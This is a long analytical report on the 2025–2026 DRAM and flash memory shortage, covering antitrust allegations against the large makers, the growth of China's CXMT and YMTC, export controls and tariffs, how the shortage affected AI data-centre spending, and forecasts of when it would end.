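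Some of the allegations look weaker given the state of the market. The judge was not convinced that AI demand explained the makers' questions to customers, because the questions began years after the AI boom. But the severe shortage began only in the autumn of 2025, and by January each maker had to work out which customers were ordering more than they needed. Companies with the same problem may well ask the same questions. The allegation would be stronger if the wording was so similar that one maker must have copied another's list, or if the makers had exchanged the answers.

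Closing Crucial is also poor evidence that Micron lowered production, because the company makes the same chips whether it sells them in shops under its own brand or to a cloud provider. A maker that expects prices to double has reason to refuse a long-term agreement at the current price, whatever its rivals do.

The factory delays could be stronger evidence, depending on when they happened and why. The slump would explain a delay in 2023, but one in late 2025 would be much harder to justify, although Micron was moving its first Idaho factory forward by then.

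By spring 2026, Samsung was earning higher margins on conventional DRAM than on HBM, according to S&P Global, yet it planned to more than triple its HBM revenue that year. Under the plaintiffs' theory, a company acting alone would have switched back to the more profitable product. But Samsung had already accepted orders for all the HBM it was equipped to make in 2026, and it expected the margin gap to narrow in 2027.

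If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal emails and planning documents that could show whether the companies coordinated these decisions. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have until December 7, 2026, to answer the complaint, and the judge has scheduled the first case management conference for January 12, 2027.

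## Could Chinese makers or governments relieve the shortage?

In January 2026, the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was the only realistic alternative to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for buyers who wanted large amounts of DRAM. Its counterpart in flash is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Both were expanding quickly, but the amount of DRAM CXMT could add in 2026 was small compared with the shortfall. YMTC could make a bigger difference to flash, mostly from 2027. Governments did little that could have increased the memory supply in 2026.

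### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT started in 2016 in the eastern city of Hefei and sells phone memory to Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo, according to SemiWiki. It hoped to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) by selling shares, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application on December 30, 2025. Memory prices had multiplied by the time it listed in July 2026. It raised $8.6 billion, and its shares rose 466% on the first day, according to *Ambitious growth plans ahead of IPO*.

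CXMT's share of the DRAM market doubled from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026 (Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026)). It grew partly because the large makers were dropping products that Chinese phone makers still needed, such as LPDDR4X (TrendForce's *CXMT* (2025)). Phone-type memory brought in 66% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. The company's LPDDR5X is as fast as its rivals' mainstream flagship chips, but a data sheet doesn't show how many good chips each wafer yields or how long they last in a server.

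YMTC shipped 13% of the world's flash bits in the third quarter of 2025 and charged 10–20% less than its foreign rivals, according to *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (NewMaxx, 2026). It was preparing its own share sale in 2026. Its two factories in Wuhan process about 200,000 wafers a month, and it plans three more that could each process 100,000, according to *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (Borecraft, 2026). ANI reports that YMTC moved the start of production at the first new factory from 2027 to the second half of 2026.

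### What do US export controls do?

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to supply chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make advanced memory. The rule originally covered DRAM with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometers or less, and flash with 128 layers or more. In December 2022, the US put YMTC on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell it. CXMT was not on that list in August 2026.

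The controls make expansion harder for YMTC and CXMT but haven't stopped either company. YMTC was mass-producing flash with 267 layers by mid-2026, according to TweakTown's *China's YMTC has climbed to third place in global NAND flash shipments*. In DRAM, the large makers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines, which Chinese companies can't buy. CXMT has to make such patterns in several steps on older machines, so a factory of a given size processes fewer wafers. Tom's Hardware describes access to advanced tools as the bottleneck for CXMT's future plans. CXMT is testing Chinese-made replacements, according to Li (2026), in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*.

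### How much of the shortfall could they cover?

Unofficial reports put CXMT's capacity at about 300,000 wafers a month in August 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix together had about 1.3 million, and Citrini Research expected Micron to have about 375,000 by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. Including the smaller makers, the world total was probably around 2.1 million.

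CXMT had about 14% of the wafers but only 9% of the revenue in the third quarter. Its prices were close to its rivals', so it probably got fewer sellable bits from each wafer, roughly 63% of the average.

The bank UBS estimated that Chinese makers would add capacity for 120,000 to 140,000 memory wafers a month in 2026, as CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports. Suppose half of that is for DRAM:

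65,000 × 0.63 ÷ 2,100,000 = 2% of world DRAM output

In March 2026, the chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, said wafer supply was 20% below demand. Closing that gap would take 25% more output, and the Chinese additions would provide about 8% of that increase. The true gap may have been smaller, because SK Group has an interest in describing supply as tight and some orders were inflated. If it was 10%, the additions would provide about 18% of the increase needed.

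Citigroup's growth forecasts for 2026 imply that flash output would have to be about 4% higher to close the gap, assuming the market was balanced in 2025. The table compares both gaps with the companies' plans, using YMTC's 16% share of flash bits in the third quarter of 2026.

| Expansion | Extra wafers a month | Extra world output | Part of the 2026 gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity added in China in 2026 | 65,000 | 2% | 8% |
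| CXMT doubling to 600,000 wafers | 300,000 | 9% | 36% |
| First new YMTC factory, when full | 100,000 | 8% | All |
| All three new YMTC factories, when full | 300,000 | 24% | All, with a large surplus |

Little of this extra supply could arrive in 2026, because new lines take 9 to 12 months to produce a worthwhile share of working chips, CRN Asia reports. CXMT's doubling depends on factories it is still building in Shanghai and Hefei, although TweakTown reports that the company has cut cleanroom construction from about two years to one. YMTC may also use some of its new space for DRAM, which would reduce the amount of flash it adds. Demand will also have grown by the time the factories reach full production.

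Phone makers have the most to gain. Two percent of world DRAM output in the third quarter of 2026 was about 84 million gigabytes a month, enough for about 10 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. The industry was shipping about 21 million fewer phones a month than a year earlier. If all the new Chinese DRAM went into phones, it would be enough to make about half of those missing phones, though some people who had put off buying one would not pay the new price.

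When Xiaomi buys memory from CXMT, other buyers benefit indirectly because Samsung has more left to sell them. This helps less with HBM, which CXMT was still trying to move into in September, according to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026).

A 2% increase in DRAM supply could have lowered prices by roughly 10%, but buyers would hardly have noticed because prices had risen about fivefold. This estimate assumes that a 10% price increase reduces demand by only 2%, since buyers who need memory urgently don't cut their orders much when prices rise. Li reports that CXMT itself expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026.

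### Did PC and phone makers buy Chinese memory?

In early February 2026, HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering Chinese memory for the first time, and HP had begun testing CXMT's chips, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried in Reuters' *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips* (2026). By August, HP, Asus and Acer were using small amounts in a few laptop models sold outside the United States.

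PC makers had good reasons not to buy more from CXMT. TechRadar reports that CXMT's DRAM cost no less than Samsung's and that buyers couldn't reserve any beyond the current quarter. PC makers were also afraid that buying more would annoy Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which still supplied nearly all their memory. A PC maker that got 5% of its DRAM from CXMT and then lost 10% of its allocation from the others would end up with less than before.

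Apple wanted chips from both Chinese companies for devices it sells in China. Chief executive Tim Cook appealed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to limit the political fallout, according to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). On August 14, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told *The Wall Street Journal* that the administration was "not in favor of that".

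But *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Lutnick had no rule to stop it. An American company needs a license to share the technical information needed for a custom chip, but it can buy standard chips from CXMT and even from YMTC. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that there "isn't a lot of customization" in iPhone memory. *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026) says that *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Apple might still have to redesign parts of its products.

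In late August, Micron's shares fell on a rumor that Washington would let Apple use memory from CXMT and YMTC after a September visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. The rumor relied heavily on a single social media post, according to *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026). Political approval might not have been enough, because Chinese phone makers were also short of DRAM and had priority for CXMT's output (Zafar, 2026, *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*).

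### The arguments over Chinese memory

Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, argued in a July letter to Lutnick that China's leading memory makers are closely tied to its military, so every purchase from them helps pay for technology with military uses. They also feared that subsidized Chinese chips would drive Western producers out of business and leave the United States dependent on China. *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) summarizes their proposals, which include adding CXMT to the Entity List and banning Chinese memory from AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure.

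The Pentagon lists both companies as Chinese military companies, but the listing doesn't prohibit commercial purchases. CXMT sued over its listing in August, according to AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026).

The argument for consumers is that any additional supplier helps when computers cost hundreds of dollars more. Evans points out that if Apple used Chinese chips in devices sold in China, it would have more memory from other suppliers for devices sold elsewhere. Lower device prices are less likely in the short term, since CXMT was charging about as much as other makers.

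Cheap Chinese chips also didn't flood the market in 2026. One merchant in Shenzhen told Yicai that some CXMT products cost more than Samsung's. Flooding is a more serious concern for the next slump, when subsidies could let CXMT and YMTC keep producing at prices that force others to cut back.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one considers the short or the long term. Since CXMT could already sell everything it made, an American order in 2026 would mainly have changed who got the chips. Over time, though, regular orders from Apple or HP would make it easier for CXMT to finance new factories and keep them busy. The extra supply would benefit consumers, but Moolenaar and Whitesides want to prevent that expansion.

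### US tariffs in January 2026

On January 14, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a few advanced AI chips, effective the next day. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines them by computing power and memory speed. For example, one group has total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered.

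The tariff did not apply to memory chips sold on their own. It also exempted AI chips for large US data centers, consumer devices, research and several other domestic uses, so it mainly affected chips going to other countries. Its stated purpose was to encourage production in the United States, but it almost certainly had no noticeable effect on the supply or price of memory.

Two days later, Lutnick made a much broader threat at the groundbreaking for Micron's New York factory. Companies that wanted to make memory could "pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026). *When the chips are down* (Teo, 2026) reports that this alarmed South Korea, which three months earlier had celebrated a deal to lower US tariffs on its goods from 25% to 15%.

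Carrying out the threat would have made the shortage worse for American buyers. Samsung's new Texas factory was for processors, and SK Hynix's Indiana plant was for packaging HBM, so neither could replace imported DRAM. Until a new memory factory opened, a $48 chip would have cost up to $96 to import. In July, Lutnick was still talking to the Korean makers about investing more in the United States, according to Financial News' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Says He Wants Micron Rival Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

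Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, blamed the administration for delaying subsidies promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds American chip factories. In his letter, Khanna cites grants of $458 million to SK Hynix and $4.74 billion to Samsung (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2026). Both grants were for the same Indiana and Texas plants, so paying them on time would not have produced more ordinary DRAM in 2026. Uncertainty about subsidies could still discourage companies from building memory factories there later.

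### What did industry groups ask for?

On June 3, carmakers, broadband companies, medical device makers and retailers sent the US government a joint letter about the shortage. In NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), they asked officials to support more factories in the United States and allied countries, remove regulatory barriers and monitor the market. They also wanted the government to "ensure" that memory capacity served every part of the economy, including consumer goods. They did not explain how, but any direct way of doing this would take memory from data centers.

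Chipmakers and their suppliers wanted to avoid that kind of intervention. On July 1, their trade association, SEMI, sent its own letter warning that policies that "distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong the shortage. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) asks for easier permits and an extension of the tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026. SEMI expected memory makers to spend $52 billion on equipment for standard 300-millimeter wafers in 2026, 29% more than the year before, but output to grow by only 19% a year.

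Both groups asked for faster approval of medical devices redesigned to use different memory chips, one of the few proposals that could have helped within months. Faster approval would let a manufacturer stop competing for scarce DDR4, though it would not increase the supply of memory. Most of the other requests concerned new factories, which could have had little effect on 2026 prices even if the government had agreed immediately.

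### China, South Korea, Japan and Europe

China did the most to increase supply, though it had been building up its memory industry long before the shortage. In November 2025, TrendForce named Chinese subsidies as one reason for CXMT's growing market share. According to Citrini Research, the government was also pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with other Chinese makers, including a YMTC subsidiary. If the effort succeeds, more factories will be able to make DRAM, but they will need time to learn the process and will face the same limits on tools.

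South Korea also supports memory factories with tax breaks, and Japan does so with grants. This support can influence where a company builds and how soon it starts, but a new factory can't make chips until its cleanroom is built. The European Union has even less influence over supply because none of the large DRAM or flash makers is European.

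## Did the shortage hold back AI itself?

The memory shortage probably slowed the growth of AI computing in 2026, but so did other shortages, and capacity still grew very fast. The largest cloud providers could afford the higher prices, though by autumn they had much less cash to spare.

### How much of cloud spending went to memory?

In August 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM and flash would account for 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending that year and 68% in 2027, according to DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). TrendForce expected their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

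The share rose mainly because prices did. TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise about 270% during 2026 and enterprise SSD prices about 235%. Most of the DRAM increase came in the first half, so the average price over the year was roughly four times the 2025 average. HBM4 did not contribute, because its contract price stayed flat from quarter to quarter, according to a TrendForce table in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026).

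The research firm SemiAnalysis had a lower estimate, putting memory's share of spending at about 8% in 2023 and 2024 and 30% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). Deloitte's figures of 30% for 2026 and 36% for 2027 come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't an independent estimate.

The amount left for processors, buildings and power depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table sets total spending in 2025 at 100 and assumes that memory took 15% of it, more than in 2024 because prices rose late in the year. Both versions use TrendForce's figure for growth in total spending.

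| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| Memory, with TrendForce's shares | 15 | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else, with TrendForce's shares | 85 | 105 | 95 |
| Memory, with SemiAnalysis's shares | 15 | 59 | 107 |
| Everything else, with SemiAnalysis's shares | 85 | 139 | 190 |

On TrendForce's figures, total spending almost doubles in 2026, but spending on everything except memory rises only 23%, then falls 9% in 2027. On SemiAnalysis's figures, non-memory spending rises 63% in 2026 and a further 37% in 2027. The 2026 increases depend on memory's share of spending in 2025. If that share was 25%, for example, non-memory spending would rise 40% in 2026 on TrendForce's figures.

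The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. SemiAnalysis published its figure in April, when it expected DRAM prices to "more than double" during the year. If memory cost 50% more than SemiAnalysis assumed and nothing else changed, memory's share would be 39% instead of 30%.

### Is 47% believable?

A 47% share for memory looks high. Deloitte puts servers at about 60% of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center. Most of the memory is inside the servers, so a 47% share would be nearly 80% of their cost, leaving only a fifth for the processors and everything else. Memory's share could be higher than this comparison suggests, because cloud providers also buy ordinary servers and storage systems, which have more memory for their price, and because expensive memory raises servers' share of the total. But Deloitte also estimates that memory is only about a quarter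 of the parts cost of some high-end AI racks.

Microsoft's own figures point to a lower share too. On April 29, 2026, Microsoft told investors that it would invest roughly $190 billion that year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. Suppose all of the $25 billion was for memory:

- If memory prices had doubled, Microsoft's total memory bill would be $50 billion, or 26% of its spending.
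- If they had quadrupled, it would be $33 billion, or 18%.
- If memory made up 47% of its spending, the bill would be $89 billion, and a $25 billion increase would mean that prices had risen by only 39%.

Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it was comparing with. If it used prices from the end of 2025, when memory was already expensive, the $25 billion leaves out part of the increase and the true share is higher.

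Meta gave less detail. In April it raised the top of its spending forecast for the year from $135 billion to $145 billion, and Mark Zuckerberg said that most of the increase came from component costs, particularly memory, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Money Pit?* (2026). That suggests Meta expected to spend $5 billion to $10 billion more on components, on top of what it had already budgeted for them in January.

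The 68% forecast for 2027 now looks even less likely. In the table, memory spending more than doubles that year, while TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by only 27%. Unless cloud providers took a much larger share of that supply, average prices would have to be about 70% higher than in 2026. TrendForce thought HBM prices might rise by 70–140%, but by November it was forecasting smaller increases for DRAM and falling prices for flash.

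A share of 30–40% for 2026 therefore seems more plausible than 47%. That is still about four or five times SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2024.

### Did HBM limit the number of AI chips?

Making an AI processor requires a processor die, HBM and advanced packaging to join them. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM then took its place. Epoch AI expected the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027.

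Two signs of a shortage were that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines in them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon also used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, but this is weaker evidence, because hardly anyone else uses HBM and AI chip designers would take most of it even in a glut.

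Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, though the second figure could be from 54% to 73%. Epoch AI attributes the rise to newer chips with more memory. Chip designers kept buying HBM, which suggests that they cared more about getting it than about its price.

By March 2026, processor dies were also a serious problem. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), describes a shortage of wafers made with N3, an advanced process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All the main AI processors were moving to N3 in 2026, and AI would use just under 60% of its output that year. The report ranks memory as the next biggest constraint.

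If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, AI companies could get about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Chiam and colleagues. Their figures imply that total HBM demand in 2026 was about 4.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough for 15 million Rubin processors at 288 gigabytes each, so the extra 700,000 would need about 5% more HBM.

Memory makers could in principle produce the extra HBM by switching wafers from conventional DRAM. At a trade ratio of three, this would take about 1.2% of the world's DRAM bits. But conventional DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so Chiam and colleagues thought customers would have to pay more than the contracted price to get the extra HBM.

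Some of the difficulty was technical, however. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second per connection. Memory makers struggled to produce enough stacks that ran at that speed, and higher prices couldn't quickly raise low yields. Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung.

Weak phone and PC sales could free capacity to make HBM, but it would yield fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. At the same trade ratio of three, makers could use that capacity to meet only about 27% of the demand. A 10% fall in shipments would let them meet about 11%.

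### Did AI computing grow more slowly?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold, but the slowdown came well before the memory shortage, so memory can't be the main cause. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026.

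Output of Google's AI chips still rose quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI reports that their combined computing power doubled. Google must have secured a lot of HBM for them, though other chip designers may have received less as a result.

AI companies and their customers still wanted more capacity than they could get. In March, Google told Meta it couldn't provide as much access to its Gemini models as Meta wanted, which delayed some of Meta's AI projects, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). Microsoft said in April that it expected to stay short of capacity at least through 2026. In October it lowered its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, according to Microsoft's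 *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But none of these companies named memory as the cause, and a shortage of processors, buildings or electricity could have had the same effect.

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, nevertheless grew 48% in the quarter to September, helped by better software. According to Microsoft (2026), the company had already quadrupled the amount of work its hardware could do for its Copilot assistant between January and July.

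The clearest example of memory holding back computers comes from Meta, where a lack of memory limits the performance of about 40% of the company's millions of servers, according to Network World's *Meta reuses old RAM in new servers with custom bridge chip* (2026). Meta designed a chip called Vistara that lets new servers use memory modules from retired ones. The 40% figure covers Meta's servers in general, so it doesn't show how much the shortage affected AI.

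### Rented computing and company-owned servers

Companies were paying more to rent AI processors by March 2026. Chiam and colleagues report that rents were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They also asked every smaller AI cloud company they knew for a small group of processors, and none had capacity available.

The owners of those Hopper chips had bought the memory before the shortage, so the rise in memory prices had not increased their costs. They could charge more because customers couldn't get enough computing power elsewhere. Scarce and expensive memory probably contributed to that lack of computing power by holding back newer systems, but so did the shortage of N3 wafers. In July, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also pointed to spot market prices as a sign that demand exceeded supply.

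Memory affected new systems more directly. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory. If servers make up 60% of a cloud provider's costs, a 20% increase in their price would raise its total costs by 12%. Hood said that Microsoft could reflect higher component prices in new contracts, which suggests that customers were starting to pay part of the increase.

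Nvidia was partly protected from these costs because, according to SemiAnalysis, it paid much less for DRAM than cloud providers did. AMD got no such discount and generally put more memory in each AI product, so the shortage made it harder for AMD to compete on price.

Businesses that buy their own servers faced large price increases. A server with 1 terabyte of DDR5 needs about 500 of the common 2-gigabyte chips. At contract prices, those chips would have cost about $4,400 in October 2025 and $24,000 in September 2026. If everything else in the server cost $15,000, the total would have risen from about $19,000 to $39,000.

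The big server makers had warned customers about this. HPE's finance chief, Marie Myers, said in December 2025 that the company expected to pass on much of the increase, according to Constellation Research's *Memory price surge may crimp on-premise AI, data center deployments* (2026). Jeff Clarke of Dell thought businesses with a problem to solve would pay market prices, while consumers would be more sensitive to the increases.

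Some businesses had a reason to rent instead of buy. Hood argued in July that higher prices hurt customers who bought their own servers more than those who used the cloud. Microsoft has an interest in saying this, but cloud providers buy on better terms than most businesses and can keep a server busy by sharing it among many customers. John Colgrove, founder of the storage company Pure Storage, expected more customers to choose its subscription plan as flash became expensive and hard to get.

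### A physical limit or just a higher cost?

For a single rich company, the memory shortage mostly meant higher costs. Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion on what would have cost about $165 billion at the old component prices. At those prices, $190 billion would have bought 15% more, provided that suppliers could deliver it. In April, Hood was confident that Microsoft could work through the physical shortages.

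The AI industry's total supply of HBM was close to fixed in 2026. If Google outbid Nvidia for a stack, Google could make more chips, but the world's total stayed the same. Higher bids could increase the supply of HBM only slowly, by giving memory makers a reason to move wafers from conventional DRAM.

More HBM alone might not have produced many more AI processors, because TSMC had few N3 wafers to spare. Extra N3 wafers might not have helped much either without more HBM. So it is hard to say how much computing the memory shortage prevented, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate.

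The big companies increased their spending despite higher prices. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that large buyers had also made nearly $2 trillion in commitments by August.

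But the four companies' combined free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. TrendForce considered it an open question whether expensive memory would eventually affect cloud providers' investment plans, according to DRAMeXchange.

The cost of memory could also change the design of AI systems. In its August statement, TrendForce suggested that cloud providers might put less DRAM in their servers or less HBM in future AI chips so they could still buy the number of servers and chips they had planned. Each would then have less memory for large models and long conversations.

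## How long was the shortage expected to last, and how does that look now?

In January 2026, predictions of how long the memory shortage would last ranged from a few months to five years. By early December, the most optimistic prediction had proved wrong, and TrendForce expected flash prices to start falling in early 2027 and DRAM prices about a year later.

### The January predictions

David McAfee of AMD made the most hopeful forecast. Engadget reports that he expected memory prices to settle within the first three to six months of 2026, but gave no reasons. No new factory could open that soon, so prices could settle only if the autumn's rush of orders died down. AMD had an interest in sounding hopeful, because it sells fewer processors when people put off buying PCs. Instead, contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of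 2026.

Micron did not expect DRAM supply to improve much before 2028, a prediction that depended on the schedule of its first Idaho factory. Williams points out that Micron was also behind on existing orders, so the factory's first chips might go to customers who were already waiting. Micron benefits when buyers expect a long shortage, because they are more willing to sign long contracts. But outsiders can test this prediction more easily than most, by checking whether the factory opens on time.

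TweakTown's *Memory crisis expected to last until 2031, supply already allocated for 2026* (2026) gives the longest estimate. It attributes the 2031 date to unnamed PC builders, component makers and other companies at CES, but doesn't explain it with any assumption about AI demand or new factories. Companies that sell PCs and parts may gain if customers hurry to buy. The article also predicted that prices would stay about the same for the first several months of 2026 because buyers had already claimed the year's supply, but DRAM contract prices almost doubled in the first quarter.

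| Prediction | Who made it | What it depended on | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices settle by about June 2026 | David McAfee, AMD | No reason given | Failed |
| Prices stay about the same for several months, then rise | Unnamed companies at CES | The year's supply was already allocated | Failed |
| New capacity starts to help in 2027 | Some analysts | Factories opening on time | Too early to judge |
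| No real relief in DRAM before 2028 | Micron | The Idaho factory's schedule | Still stands |
| Shortages might last until 2031 | Unnamed companies at CES | No reason given | Too early to judge |

The predictions for 2027 and 2028 are compatible, because a factory can produce its first wafers in one year but not benefit buyers until the next.

### Did later predictions get longer?

In July 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage and that demand would exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030 (杨, *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后*). Kwak assumed that AI data centers would keep ordering more memory even as SK Hynix expanded, and pointed to the long-term agreements that customers were signing. In October, when it had agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, the company again warned that the shortage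 could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

These agreements are good evidence that buyers were worried, but weaker evidence about 2030. A cloud provider might sign one as insurance even if it thinks a shortage in 2028 is unlikely. Kwak's July prediction was also narrower than it sounds, because SK Hynix is Nvidia's main memory partner and could have more orders than it can fill while other makers have chips to spare.

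SK Hynix also had a lot to gain from the prediction. Kwak gave the July interview just after the company raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States. Investors became less confident afterwards. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9% on the day of its record results. The company had also postponed selling shares in Solidigm, its US flash business, and Kwak blamed the volatile market.

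Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, was more cautious. In June, he said only that it was unclear when supply would catch up with demand, 杨 reports.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that AI hardware would be scarce for another two to three years, until late 2028 or 2029. TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever* takes this to be about memory. Intel mainly sells processors and loses sales when PC makers can't get memory, so it has less reason than SK Hynix to exaggerate the memory shortage. But Tan's prediction depends on AI companies continuing to expand, and Intel hopes to sell them processors.

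Gerry Chen, chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules and SSDs, gave a more detailed timetable on November 2. He said the worst period would last until the end of June 2027 and that supply would not match demand before the second half of 2028. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that Chen saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" for 2027 because AI servers and business customers were taking most of the DRAM.

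Team Group buys its chips, so it knows how hard they are to get. Chen said its suppliers did not deliver enough under its contracts, and that it paid 30–50% above the contract price for the rest on the spot market. But rising prices also make the chips in its warehouse more valuable. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter. If Chen's prediction about prices included flash, it soon looked doubtful, because the contract price of basic flash fell the same month.

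### The order cuts of late 2026

On November 25, TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 revenue to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for flash, because some cloud providers had been reducing orders since the start of the fourth quarter. These are still increases of 69% and 29%, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

The cuts came from Chinese cloud providers, which couldn't get enough AI processors and so needed less memory for servers. They also had large stocks of memory and were competing hard on the price of AI output, Evertiq reports. Early in the quarter, some of them reduced their 2027 orders for server DRAM, except for the amounts committed under long-term agreements. By the middle of the quarter they were cutting SSD orders too, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

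DRAM revenue can grow by 69% with only small price increases during 2027, because prices were already so high at the end of 2026. On November 18, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 3–8% in the second, and then 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. A week later it thought they might not rise at all in the second half. With the middle of each range and no increase after June, the price index that started at 100 in the summer of 2025 would develop like this:

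- End of 2026: 601
- First quarter of 2027: 601 × 1.075 = 646
- Second quarter: 646 × 1.055 = 682
- Second half: 682

The average for 2027 would be 673, 43% higher than the 2026 average of 472. The rest of the revenue growth would have to come from selling about 18% more memory or from a larger share of expensive products such as HBM. A phone maker negotiating in late 2027 would therefore pay about 13% more than at the end of 2026, even though the industry's annual revenue had risen by more than two-thirds.

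The flash forecast looks much weaker compared with recent revenue. Flash makers took in about $100 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the forecast $419 billion is only 5% more than a year at that rate. If they sell flash at a rate 25% higher than in that quarter, the average price would have to be about 16% lower for revenue to match the forecast.

### Why do flash and DRAM go different ways?

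American cloud providers took the DRAM that Chinese companies no longer wanted, but not all of the flash. They raised their SSD forecasts for 2027 by less than the Chinese companies cut theirs.

Suppose makers can deliver 100 units each of DRAM and flash, and customers want 110 units of DRAM and 102 of flash. Chinese companies cut their orders by 5 units of each. Customers still want 105 units of DRAM, so buyers who had been turned away take the canceled units and makers still sell everything. Flash orders fall to 97. Even if American companies add 2 units, flash orders reach only 99, and makers have to lower the price to sell the last unit.

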